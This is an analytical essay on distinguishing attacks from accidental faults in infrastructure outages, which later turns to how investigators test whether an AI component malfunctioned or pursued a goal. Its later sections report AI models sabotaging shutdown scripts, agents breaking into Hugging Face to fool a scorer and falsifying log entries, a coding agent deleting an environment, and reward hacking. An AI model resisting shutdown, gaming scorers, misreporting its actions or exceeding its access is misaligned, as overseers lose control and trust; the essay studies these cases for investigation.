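Some evidence supports a number like 0.6. On the day of a Verizon outage in January, Hochstein forecast in *Verizon outage report predictions* (2026) that investigators would find planned maintenance among the contributing factors, because it had played a part in the last four major telecom outages he had read about. One of them cut off emergency calls on the Australian network Optus during a firewall upgrade. Four remembered cases are a small sample, and a true rate of 60 per cent would produce four in a row about 13 per cent of the time. AT&T's nationwide outage of February 2024 also fits, since the company blamed an incorrect process used while expanding its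 network, according to Fox Business' *AT&T reveals likely cause of outage that affected customers nationwide* (2024). Quartz's *A massive cell phone outage wasn't a cyberattack, AT&T says* reports that people online were blaming China or Russia during the outage.

An operator's own incident log is a better source of base rates, but unrecognised attacks appear in it as faults.

The probabilities can be multiplied only if each one takes account of the observations already used. A fault that begins during work at a site is more likely than other faults to be located there. The 0.8 must therefore be the chance that isolating the site restores service, given that the trouble began just after work on it. In experiments for a doctoral thesis at Cranfield University, Carr found that individuals could not correctly handle the dependencies between pieces of information as evidence accumulated.

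### An insider who waits for maintenance

The 0.05 figure applies to an attacker who does not know the maintenance schedule. A contractor or employee knows it, and may choose that hour because any trouble will look like a botched job. For such an attacker, the probability of this timing might be 0.5. The ratio is then 0.5/0.6, or five-sixths, which is only weak evidence against an attack. If the insider works only through the site in question, isolating it will stop the attack as reliably as it stops a fault.

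Suppose insiders carry out one attack in five. The figures in each row of the table are multiplied together, and the products are then scaled to add up to 100 per cent.

| Explanation | Prior | Trouble follows work | Isolation restores service | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.98 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4704 | 99.61% |
| Attack by an outsider | 0.016 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.00024 | 0.05% |
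| Attack by an insider | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.0016 | 0.34% |

The probability of an attack is now 0.39 per cent, about six times the earlier figure. If it was an attack, there is an 87 per cent chance that an insider carried it out, even though insiders were initially the rarer kind of attacker.

Whether a 0.39 per cent probability of an attack justifies action depends on what the action costs and how much it could save. If checking who used which account costs $10,000, and catching a saboteur early saves $5 million, the check is worthwhile whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.2 per cent. The calculation without the insider gave a probability below that threshold.

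Account records are also worth checking because they would look very different after an attack than after a fault. Suppose somebody used the technician's account from an unknown address, and the probability of this is 0.5 if there was an attack and 0.01 if there was a fault. The odds of an attack then rise fifty-fold, and its probability rises to about 16 per cent.

### A Bayesian network for floodgates

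A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. These probabilities are easy to invent, but Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2021) tried to get real ones for Dutch floodgates in *Bayesian network model to distinguish between intentional attacks and accidental technical failures*. Their network covers one problem, a sensor that reports the wrong water level. A false reading can open the gate and cause a flood, or close it and delay cargo ships. Replacing the sensor fixes the problem if the sensor is broken, but if someone attacked it, they can still get in the same way.

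The network has three layers. In the middle is the major cause, which is either an intentional attack or an accidental technical failure. Above it are eight conditions that existed beforehand. Five of them make an attack more probable:

- easy physical access
- easy network access
- software in the sensor
- no firmware updates
- no check on the integrity of the sensor's data

The other three make a technical failure more likely: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to weather, fouling or passing ships. The bottom layer holds test results, such as whether a second sensor is also wrong or the readings return to normal after cleaning.

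The experts had originally listed 14 conditions, which can be present or absent in 16,384 combinations. Grouping them into eight left 256 combinations, still far too many to ask anyone about. Chockalingam and colleagues therefore reduced the number of questions to nine by using a DeMorgan model, a formula that calculates the probability for every combination from one number per condition and one for causes nobody listed.

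In an invented example that omits the formula's extra number, easy physical access alone gives a 0.3 probability that the cause is an attack, and a missing integrity check alone gives 0.2. With both present, the probability that neither leads to an attack is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, which leaves 0.44 for an attack. If poor maintenance halves that probability, the result is 0.22. This shortcut assumes that the conditions act independently, which would be false if an attacker needed both physical access and an unpatched sensor.

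The probabilities came from ten people with experience of safety or security in Dutch water management, five in a workshop and five through a questionnaire. Each answered alone, on a scale that paired words with numbers. The workshop group then discussed why their answers differed, but did not have to agree. The researchers averaged the answers with equal weights, leaving out missing ones. They relied on people's estimates because the sector reported few or no attacks and the owners would not share their failure reports.

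The researchers demonstrated the network on two made-up scenarios, and no operator used it on a working floodgate during the study. In the first scenario, outsiders could not easily reach the sensor or its cable, maintenance was poor, the cable had deteriorated and cleaning the sensor corrected the readings. The network rated a technical failure as more likely. In the second, maintenance was good, anyone could reach the cable and the second sensor was also wrong, and the network rated an attack as more likely. Experts had already said that these conditions pointed to those causes, so the demonstration confirms little more than that the arithmetic works. The researchers acknowledge that they have yet to establish how much an operator should trust the answer.

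Two sensors of the same make in the same water can foul in the same week, which is a common-cause failure. An operator who takes two wrong readings as a sign of attack will sometimes mistake algae fouling for an attack and call the police.

The method seems worth keeping. Chockalingam and colleagues first described it in *Combining Bayesian Networks and Fishbone Diagrams to Distinguish between Intentional Attacks*, and *A Prototype Tool for Distinguishing Attacks and Technical Failures* turns it into software for control rooms. The method's main practical benefit may be its list of tests, which operators can agree on before a failure. Its probabilities apply to one type of Dutch floodgate at one threat level, so other operators would have to collect their own.

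### Whether the outages of November 2026 were too many for chance

The ground stop of 13 November 2026 came during a run of outages. Surfing Complexity's *Incidents in the news* lists nine between 12 and 17 November, at Microsoft 365, the FAA, the payroll software company Workday, the AI company Anthropic, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA), Apple and Marriott.

Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA gave explanations for their failures that had little in common, but none reported an attack or blamed an AI component. Microsoft's trouble began with a software defect introduced in July, according to Kehoe's *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*. The defect surfaced when extra traffic reached a group of servers that already had nearly 14 per cent of their capacity out of service. The Los Angeles Times article *‘It’s not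 fine’* reports that JPMorgan Chase blamed an internal software bug, Apple an internal update and the NSA a problem during scheduled maintenance.

Many people doubted that the failures were a coincidence. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that pure coincidence across so many critical systems was "statistically improbable". MIT professor Stuart Madnick could not rule out coincidence but called the sequence highly unlikely (Jones, 2026, *This Is A Cyber Attack. All Day*). Senator Josh Hawley said that if it was a coincidence, it was the greatest in the history of the world (The Week, *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*).

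The chance of six or more outages in a week depends on how often such outages normally happen. If they occur independently at a steady average of λ a week, the chance of exactly k in a week is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, the Poisson distribution. The second column below shows the sum of these chances for all k of six or more. The third shows the chance that at least one of a year's 52 calendar weeks has six or more outages. The fourth shows the chance that this happens in any seven-day period during the year, whenever it starts, calculated with a standard approximation.

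| Average per week | Six or more in a given week | At least one such calendar week in a year | At least one such seven-day stretch in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06% | 3% | about 12% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 58% | about 90% |

If major outages average two a week, most years would contain a cluster of six, but if they average one a week, such a cluster is rare. The fourth column is the fairer test because nobody chose these dates in advance. Of the nine outages on the list, four fell in the calendar week that ended on Sunday 15 November and five in the next, so a tally by calendar week would show no week with six.

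The average depends on what counts as a major outage. *Why it feels like your favorite websites keep going down* (Eadicicco, 2025) reports that Cisco's monitoring service had logged 12 by mid-November 2025, or about one every four weeks. Network World's *2026 network outage report and internet health check* (2026) reports that the same service recorded 587 network outages worldwide in a single week of July 2026, most of which would not make the news. At a rate of one major outage every four weeks, the chance of six in a given week would be about one in three million. But that calculation compares different kinds of outage, because Cisco's service could not have logged a failure on the NSA's internal network, which does not connect to the public internet. Anyone counting the outages in a cluster has to use the same definition that produced the average.

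Writers applied the rule more loosely as the week went on. On 16 November, STL.News' *Three Major Outages* (2026) counted three outages in five days. Protos (2026) later included the National Weather Service's website, which had been down for about an hour. Jones extended the period to 22 November and added flight delays at Delta and an apparent hack of an FBI database.

Press attention has the same effect but is harder to notice. Suppose two such outages happen in an average week and only one makes the national news. After the ground stop, reporters cover them all, so six reported outages that week are equivalent to three in a normal week. At an average of one reported outage a week, the chance of three or more is 8 per cent, while the chance of six or more is 0.06 per cent. Social media rumours had also predicted a global cyberattack for 17 November, and people connected the real outages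 with that prediction, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026).

Counting outages the same way over the whole period would settle more than any of this. Rob Karas of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said on 18 November that his team had compared the week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them "up a little bit", but not significantly, according to MeriTalk (2026). He did not publish the figures. If the week he used ended on 15 November, the comparison also left out five of the nine outages on the list.

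Other measures look worse. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an analysis by the researcher Rohit Krishnan, who found no worse run of outages since August 2013. Downdetector, a site where users report problems, received 6.4 million US reports in seven days, four times the usual number, according to UA.News' *In the US, Downdetector recorded 6.4 million outage reports in a week*. But 3.9 million of those were about Microsoft, and the remaining 2.5 million are about one and a half times the total for a usual week.

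These findings are compatible if the number of failures was close to normal but a few affected unusually many people. One very large failure needs its own explanation, but it is not evidence that the others were connected.

### How much a lack of evidence proves

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on 16 November that he had "98% certainty" that the country was not seeing a cyberattack. His reasons were that nobody had claimed responsibility and that officials saw no suspicious traffic, according to Hindustan Times' *Homeland Security chief says AI likely caused recent spate of outages* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) points out that he did not explain how he arrived at the percentage. In the same interview, he repeated an unnamed technology executive's theory that self-repairing AI programs were overwhelming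 older systems, but he offered no evidence for it.

It is also unclear what the 98 per cent referred to. If it was the chance that any one outage was not an attack, and the six outages were independent, the chance that none of them was an attack would be 0.98⁶, or about 89 per cent. That would leave about an 11 per cent chance of at least one attack, compared with 2 per cent if the figure covered all six outages together.

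According to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Cornered on Spate of Major Outages*, the presenter Becky Quick objected on CNBC that officials had only said they saw no signs of an attack, which was different from saying there had definitely not been one. She was right, because finding no signs makes an attack less likely without ruling it out, and how much less likely depends on how often an attack would leave signs. If the prior probability of an attack is 2 per cent, and a fault would almost never leave signs of one, then finding none within a few days lowers that probability to 0.4 per cent when an attack would leave visible traces in that time 80 per cent of the time. If a careful attacker would leave them only 10 per cent of the time, the probability falls only to 1.8 per cent.

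Chris Krebs, a former director of CISA, gave a better argument in WKNO's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026), because he described what each kind of attack should look like. Ransomware would have locked screens with a demand for payment and caused problems for at least a day, whereas United recovered in an hour and a half. A destructive attack by a state would have caused much longer outages, and probably nobody would have noticed espionage. His list leaves out a saboteur who wants the damage to pass for malfunction and would therefore aim for short, intermittent failures.

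An operator who takes a base rate from the past ten years will underestimate the likelihood of an attack if attacks have recently become easier. In the same week, according to the Los Angeles Times, the FBI warned that criminals and state-aligned hackers had been using ARTEX, an AI tool that automates intrusions, against organisations in many sectors since at least August.

### A shared cause without an attacker

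Even if there were too many outages to be explained by chance, an attack was not necessarily the cause. Marlin suspected a shared vendor, update or dependency, possibly AI. Herbert Lin of Stanford thought it very unlikely that a common agent was behind all the outages, but was not ready to rule it out. Marcus Rogers of Purdue University thought something was wrong in the system itself, and asked how companies that did not yet know the cause could already know it was not an attack.

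Hurried patching was the most popular explanation for a shared cause. AI tools now find security flaws faster than organisations can safely install the fixes, and rushed updates break things. Krebs, Senator Mark Warner and Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton all proposed versions of this. The journalist Nicole Perlroth gave the fullest version, which The Daily Jagran's *Tech Outages Spark 'Vulncalypse' Warnings Over Rapid AI Adoption* reproduces. She wrote that vulnerabilities were turning up at three times the rate of a year earlier, and that attackers now exploited them an average of seven days before a fix was available. On this account, AI contributed to the outages without running any of the failed systems.

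This kind of pressure can cause clusters of major outages without any single trigger. Suppose half of all weeks are heavy patching weeks with an average of three major outages, and the other half have an average of one. The overall average is two a week, but the chance of six or more in a given week is 4.2 per cent, compared with 1.7 per cent if every week averaged two.

There is little direct evidence, though. Surfing Complexity found explicit reports of vulnerability fixes for only one of the nine outages, the NSA's. The Cato Institute, a think tank, also attributes the banks' problems to security patches, but JPMorgan Chase mentioned only a software bug. Microsoft's defect dated from July, and the FAA's contractor was converting copper lines to fibre. Karas's comparison is also evidence against a sudden wave of patching failures, but it would miss a gradual one, because a year of growing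 pressure would have raised his 52-week baseline.

Rands in Repose's *Is Everything Broken?* suggests a more ordinary explanation. Companies finish a lot of complicated work in the two or three weeks before Black Friday, the late-November shopping day, to prepare for the extra traffic. That could affect banks and payment systems, but hardly the NSA. Change records would help distinguish the two theories. If patching caused the outages, security fixes should make up an unusually large share of the changes behind them that week. If Black Friday preparation caused them, similar clusters of outages should appear every November, mostly in companies that sell things or move money.

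### Mistakes in both directions

Investigators have mistaken attacks for faults and faults for attacks. The best-known cases all involved ordinary automation, without AI.

In early 2000, sewage pumps in Maroochy Shire, Queensland, kept stopping when they should have been running, and alarms failed to reach the central computer. The radio control system was new, so engineers first looked for problems with the installation. According to the Queensland Court of Appeal in *R v Boden* (2002), an engineer from the installer traced the corrupt messages to pumping station 14. He inspected the station, found nothing wrong and gave it a different number. Any later message carrying the number 14 would have to be fake, and such messages kept arriving. An impostor was far more likely than a fault to produce that result, so this simple test provided better evidence than weeks of ambiguous symptoms.

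The impostor was Vitek Boden, who had worked for the installer. The council had since turned him down for a job. His commands released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage into parks and waterways. Timing is weaker evidence when an attacker, like Boden, knows the system and strikes while everyone expects a new installation to have faults.

The system that manages the container terminals at the port of Nagoya, Japan, stopped on the morning of 4 July 2023. Staff first treated it as a system failure. Then a printer produced a ransom demand in the name of LockBit, a ransomware group, and engineers found the servers encrypted. The terminals reopened on 6 July. Ransomware is much easier to identify than sabotage because the attacker wants the victim to know about the attack.

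The opposite mistake happened in Illinois in November 2011, after a pump burned out at a small water utility near Springfield. The utility's records contained a login from a Russian internet address, and a state intelligence centre reported a foreign intrusion. The login was five months old and belonged to a contractor who had been on holiday in Russia when the utility asked him to look at some data. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security found no evidence of an attack. The intelligence centre had in effect assumed that a Russian login would almost never occur without an attack, and a phone call to the contractor would have corrected that before the report went out.

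It is unclear whether the 2021 incident at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, was an attack or a mistake. That February the county sheriff announced that an intruder had taken over a computer at the plant and raised the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye) from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the cursor moving and reversed the change. Two years later the former city manager said that an employee had probably changed the setting by mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The plant's computers had shared one password for remote access, so a login would not have shown who was using it.

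## Deciding whether an AI component malfunctioned or pursued a goal

When an AI component is involved in a failure and nobody attacked the system, the component may have malfunctioned, followed a bad instruction or objective, or pursued an outcome its operators did not want. Investigators can rarely tell which from a log alone, so they need experiments.

They also need a definition of "pursued" that does not depend on whether the machine is conscious, since no one can check that after an outage.

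### What intent can mean for a machine

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) defines intent by what an agent would do if circumstances were different. An agent intends an outcome of its action if another action would have been just as good for it, had that action also guaranteed the outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. She intends the growth, because she would have no reason to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Now suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car. He does not intend to destroy the car, even if he knew it would happen, because he would still want the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway.

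The same reasoning applies to the agent in the invented city, which was meant to reduce stops on the main road and falsely recorded the side street as closed. Suppose the false closure prevents 100 stops an hour and leaving the record alone prevents 40. If the side street's light were certain to stay red whatever the agent did, leaving the record alone would also prevent 100 stops, so by this definition the agent intended the red light. The closure also sends a delivery firm's drivers on a detour. If that detour were certain to happen anyway, leaving the record alone would still prevent only 40 stops, so the detour is a side effect.

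In simplified symbols, let U measure how well an action serves the agent's objective. The agent intends outcome o of action a if there is an alternative a′ for which

U(a) ≤ U(a′, with o guaranteed)

For the red light the inequality is 100 ≤ 100, which is true, and for the detour it is 100 ≤ 40, which is false. The full definition uses expected values and allows for several reasons that are sufficient only in combination. It then takes the smallest set of outcomes that satisfies the inequality, which excludes side effects. It counts means as well as ends, so a robot that has to stay switched on to fetch coffee intends to stay switched on.

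Ward and colleagues built on an earlier definition of intention by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), under which an agent could intend outcomes it had no power over. For example, a video recommender that scores points for watch time would score highest if the viewer fell asleep with the app running. Under the older definition, the recommender could intend this even if it had no way to cause it.

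An agent's intentions depend partly on its beliefs, which engineers can't reliably read out of a neural network. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a definition of intent based only on behaviour: a system intended an outcome if it acts differently when that outcome is guaranteed. They prove that this definition agrees with the belief-based one for a system that always chooses the best available policy and changes policy only for a strict gain. Real models meet those conditions approximately at best, so a behavioural test provides evidence of intent, not proof.

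The behavioural version of intent covers a very broad range of systems, as its designers acknowledge. A thermostat arguably qualifies, because it stops heating a room that is already warm. So does the hand-written signal software that kept three cars waiting for twenty minutes to save the main road some delay. Intent in this sense is not enough to tell goal-directed behaviour from a bad objective, so investigators also have to see how the system responds when somebody obstructs it.

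### Five tests, in order

The tests below need a copy of the agent, in the version that failed, connected to a simulator instead of real traffic lights.

Investigators replay the episode by running the agent on the logged inputs many times, because its output can vary. If the false closure appears only when the log includes a corrupted sensor message, a fault upstream is the likely cause. If it also appears with clean inputs, the cause is probably in the instructions, the objective or the model. Failing to reproduce the behaviour proves little without enough runs. An act that occurs in 2 per cent of runs has a 67 per cent chance of never appearing in 20 replays, and investigators would need about 150 replays to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

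Investigators can test whether unclear instructions led the agent to record false closures. Its task was to reduce stops, and perhaps nobody had told it that closure records must be true. Investigators add that rule, state that it takes priority over reducing stops, and run the episode again. If the false closures cease, the ambiguity was at least a contributing factor, though the agent may still have the same aim and merely be obeying a stronger rule about how to achieve it. If the false closures continue despite a plain prohibition, ambiguity is a poor explanation. Either the agent does not follow instructions reliably or something else influences it more than the instructions do.

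Investigators can test a supposed motive by removing it. In the simulator, they hold the main road's light at green whatever the records contain, so a false closure no longer helps keep that road moving. If the agent still enters one, keeping the main road moving was not the reason, at least not by itself. Suppose the agent entered false closures in 12 of 20 ordinary runs and in none of 20 runs with the motive removed. If removing the motive made no difference, all 12 would fall in the ordinary runs by chance about once in 44,000 times. With 3 of 5 against 0 of 5, that chance is one in 12, so five runs of each kind are too few.

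The change must also affect only the motive. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to translate French text that contained instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make the explosive, it refused. It more likely refused because the added sentence named the explosive in English and drew attention to the danger than because it had intended to teach the user, as a naive reading of the test would imply.

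Investigators can block the agent's first route by removing its permission to edit closures, then watch what it does next. A malfunctioning agent might repeat the failed command or stop. Simple software with a bad objective picks the best timing still available to it. If the agent finds a different way to keep the side street red, such as giving it a green phase of zero seconds, that is evidence of goal-directed behaviour. In another demonstration, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". When the user said "apple", GPT-4 approved of the apple and then hinted at a yellow tropical fruit, but it stopped hinting when the user said "banana".

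When an agent's first route fails and it tries another, this is suspicious only if the second route leads to the same unwanted outcome. Buyers pay for agents that find another way when a database is down, so persistence alone should not cause alarm.

Many models write out reasoning before they act. Investigators will naturally read it early for ideas, but they should weigh it last, by comparing it with their test results. The text may omit the factor that made the difference, or offer so many reasons that it is impossible to tell which one mattered. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese language model, endorsed many motives at once when researchers tested how often it would blow the whistle in an email about funding. The researchers changed only the recipient. The model disclosed the problem to a board in 88 per cent of runs and to investors in 65 per cent, but to a regulator in only 23 per cent and a landlord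 in 11 per cent. A whistleblower who mainly wanted accountability would presumably favour the regulator, so the pattern suggests that the model was protecting recipients with money at stake.

If the agent in the hypothetical city wrote "a closure will keep the main road moving" just before it ordered a closure, and it stopped ordering closures once they no longer brought any benefit, the two findings support each other. If it wrote that a crew had reported roadworks, investigators can search its inputs for the report. Finding none would show that the explanation was false, but the agent could have either made it up or misread its messages.

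### When the objective itself is wrong

A bad objective can produce behaviour that looks like defiance. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained software to control a simulated car joining a motorway from a slip road. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. They wanted short journeys for everyone but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller models merged, but larger ones learned to stop the car on the slip road, because merging slowed the more numerous cars on the motorway and so lowered the average.

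Suppose twenty cars travel at 25 metres a second while a car waiting to join them stands still. The average speed of all 21 is 500/21, or 23.8 metres a second. If the car merges and all 21 slow to 20, the average falls to 20, so a reward based on average speed is higher when the car never merges.

The study concerned merging cars, but signal software rewarded for average speed can likewise raise its reward by holding a short queue on a side street. Investigators can check for this without any theory of intent by calculating the reward for the behaviour they saw and for the behaviour they wanted. If the unwanted behaviour scores higher, the component did what it was trained to do, and the error is in the specification. A malfunction would usually lower the score. The calculation does not rule out goal-directed behaviour, which may also involve a faulty objective, so investigators still have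 to block the behaviour and see whether the system finds another way to get the same result.

Sometimes a system learns the wrong goal even though its reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program ran past it to the end. Ward and colleagues use this as an example of their test. Placing the coin directly in front of the program guaranteed the outcome it was supposed to pursue, but its behaviour didn't change, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running to the right. Training with coins in many places fixed the problem.

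Checking the reward formula would not have revealed this error, because the formula was correct and the training levels were misleading. It is still best classified as a specification error, because the training levels helped define the program's task. A signal controller trained only on weekday traffic could make the same kind of mistake on a Sunday, even with a sensible reward.

### Apparent resistance to shutdown

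In 2025, Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script. The models were solving simple maths problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. The report started a well-known dispute over machine motives, and many readers took the sabotage as a sign of a survival instinct.

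Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the experiment that year with the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had to collect problems one at a time and submit all the answers at the end. The shutdown warning arrived with the third problem, before the model had submitted anything, so accepting the shutdown meant failing the task. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to ask for another problem. They ran each version 1,000 times.

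| Version of the experiment | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown if one comes | 84% |
| Told that allowing the shutdown outranks every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and told that the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the answers are in | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with 500 runs of each.

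The last row tests the model's motive. The model stopped resisting once it had finished its task, so it had probably resisted in order to finish. If it had a survival instinct, the threat of replacement should have triggered that instinct, but the threat changed nothing. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour better than a drive to survive, though it allowed that the model might still have a mild preference for survival.

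The 7 per cent figure overstates the resistance because it counts models that tried to save their work or submit early as non-compliant, along with those that tampered with the script. The clearer instructions ranked the shutdown first and also told the model to keep asking for problems, because in some runs it had treated silence as the way to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84 to 100 per cent may therefore come from a better explanation of the procedure rather than from the ranking. Finding no resistance in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an agent that faced such a choice 10,000 times a year could resist about 30 times.

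Gemini's reasoning text suggests another weakness, which affects the original and new experiments equally. The team had an AI model classify the reasoning in non-compliant runs, and people checked a sample. Among non-compliant runs without an advance warning, 33 per cent contained reasoning about whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. With the warning, the share was 89 per cent, although there were far fewer non-compliant runs. A model whose reasoning treats the shutdown as possibly part of a puzzle may behave differently when the shutdown is real.

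Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, with less success. Its strongest wording told the model to allow a shutdown even if the task was incomplete, and said this took priority over any other instruction. OpenAI's reasoning models often disabled the script anyway. The DeepMind team tested Palisade's wording in its own version of the experiment and found that it worked less well than the team's. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models and confirms that the wording matters. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where an operator would normally put standing instructions like this.

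The two groups disagree less than the headlines suggested. One of Palisade's researchers later agreed that the resistance to shutdown came largely from a drive to complete the task, and denied that Palisade had ever claimed a survival instinct. There is still disagreement about how reassuring this is. By Ward and colleagues' definition, a model that stays on to finish its task intends to stay on, as a means of finishing it. A critic of the DeepMind study argued that this is the danger, because staying on helps with almost any task. A member of the study's team replied that a goal that comes from the instructions is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task, because the operator can add a rule that takes priority.

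The reply makes rewriting the instruction a sensible first repair, but because the two groups' results differ, an operator still has to test the exact wording on the exact model in use, and test it again after every update.

### Reading motives from transcripts

Laboratory tests start with a suspected motive, but after a real incident, investigators may have to find the motive in the transcripts, as happened at OpenAI in 2026. That July, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* gave the early explanation that the agents wanted to steal the test answers.

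METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came to a somewhat different conclusion. Two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning. They concluded that the agents' main goal seemed to be to find out how the automated scorer judged their work so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended.

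To reach this conclusion, the investigators selected the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of recruitment and had AI analysts tag every motive in their transcripts. The analysts tagged an interest in the scorer in 97 transcripts, and an interest in task solutions or records of other attempts in 89. At least 86 agents therefore had both tags, so the tags are useless for ranking those two motives. The analysts also chose a primary motive for each agent, which was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR adds that the two were often hard to separate, since an agent might want those records to learn about the scorer.

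The analysts used other tags less often: opportunistic exploration in 44 transcripts, a direct assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help other agents in 21. Many agents had no clear idea how the break-in would help them and hoped to find something useful.

METR acknowledges that this analysis is rough. Its staff had no time to inspect the tags in detail. The AI analysts made errors that went unnoticed for a while, and they tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, which could make its motives look more reasonable than they were. The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that the analysts had misled it. Agents had falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, although every case METR found was an obvious, small-scale trial.

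The agents' reasoning may be more trustworthy than the rest of the transcript. They worked hard to change the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in changing that of their reasoning, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read it. Even if the recorded reasoning is candid, that would not show that the reasons the agents wrote down were the ones that drove them.

METR had better grounds for rejecting a simple misunderstanding. The instructions clearly required the agents to use one specified method, and the agents discussed that restriction at length. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, the investigators found strong evidence that agents knew the conduct was unintended, and they found no agent that had concluded the break-in was part of its task. One agent wrote that the action was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its task was impossible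 and its peers were taking part. The requests that agents received from one another leave some ambiguity. OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate in certain cases, and they may have treated those requests as instructions. Nobody tested this during the investigation.

A research model that OpenAI had since locked away accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and METR could not run it. The investigators therefore could not replay an episode, give the model the scorer's code and see whether it still went after Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved and recreate similar situations. The evidence that the agents were pursuing a goal is strong, since hundreds of them worked on several ways of fooling the same scorer, but without such experiments the ranking of their motives is much less certain.

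### Anecdotes and counts

Striking quotations from a machine's reasoning can mislead people, as anecdotes about animals have done before. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. In the most famous anecdote of that period, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird". Her trainers thought she had coined a name, but sceptics pointed out that she might just have seen some water and a bird.

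The UK AI Security Institute researchers find three faults in the older work that they want the newer work to avoid. The earlier scientists attributed human traits to other agents too readily, relied too much on anecdote and description, and lacked a strong theory of what they were looking for.

The criticism, made in July 2025, that the evidence is anecdotal is harder to sustain now. Palisade's experiments include at least 100,000 trials. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder. METR (2026) also rates incidents separately on how far an agent overstepped its limits and how much it deceived people. The Hugging Face investigation had over a thousand transcripts.

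Quantitative evidence doesn't resolve all of the criticism, however. Forty-four incidents in an unknown number of runs don't establish a rate, and companies notice dramatic incidents more easily than dull ones. METR's scale for overstepping measures how far beyond the user's boundaries an agent "knowingly" went, so a rater has to decide what the agent knew before giving a score. That builds a human trait into the measurement, which is part of what Summerfield and colleagues warned about. Repeating an ambiguous test 100,000 times doesn't remove the ambiguity, as the dispute over the shutdown experiments showed. DeepMind's five variations of the situation, designed to see what mattered, did more to explain the behaviour than another 100,000 repetitions would have.

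Ward and colleagues' definition partly supplies the missing theory, because it specifies in advance what result would count against a supposed motive. Investigators could apply it to a signal agent without deciding whether the agent resembles a person, a chimpanzee or neither.

### The Kiro dispute

Companies have their own reasons to prefer one explanation over another. In December 2025, a service of Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), was interrupted after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, change it. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* reports, citing the Financial Times, that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

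Amazon rejected the newspaper's conclusion. It blamed user error, a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and said the same could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 geographic regions, and no customer asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence and said the engineer had broader permissions than expected.

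The parties also disagree about a second outage. The Financial Times reported at least two outages. Amazon first said that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, and later said that the claim of a second event affecting AWS was entirely false. Both statements could be true if something went wrong in a system outside AWS, but Amazon did not mention such a problem in its denial.

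Outsiders have little evidence to check either account against. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS never released its internal report and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. Amazon has the records, but it also sells Kiro, so "user error" is a more convenient finding for it than a deletion by its own agent.

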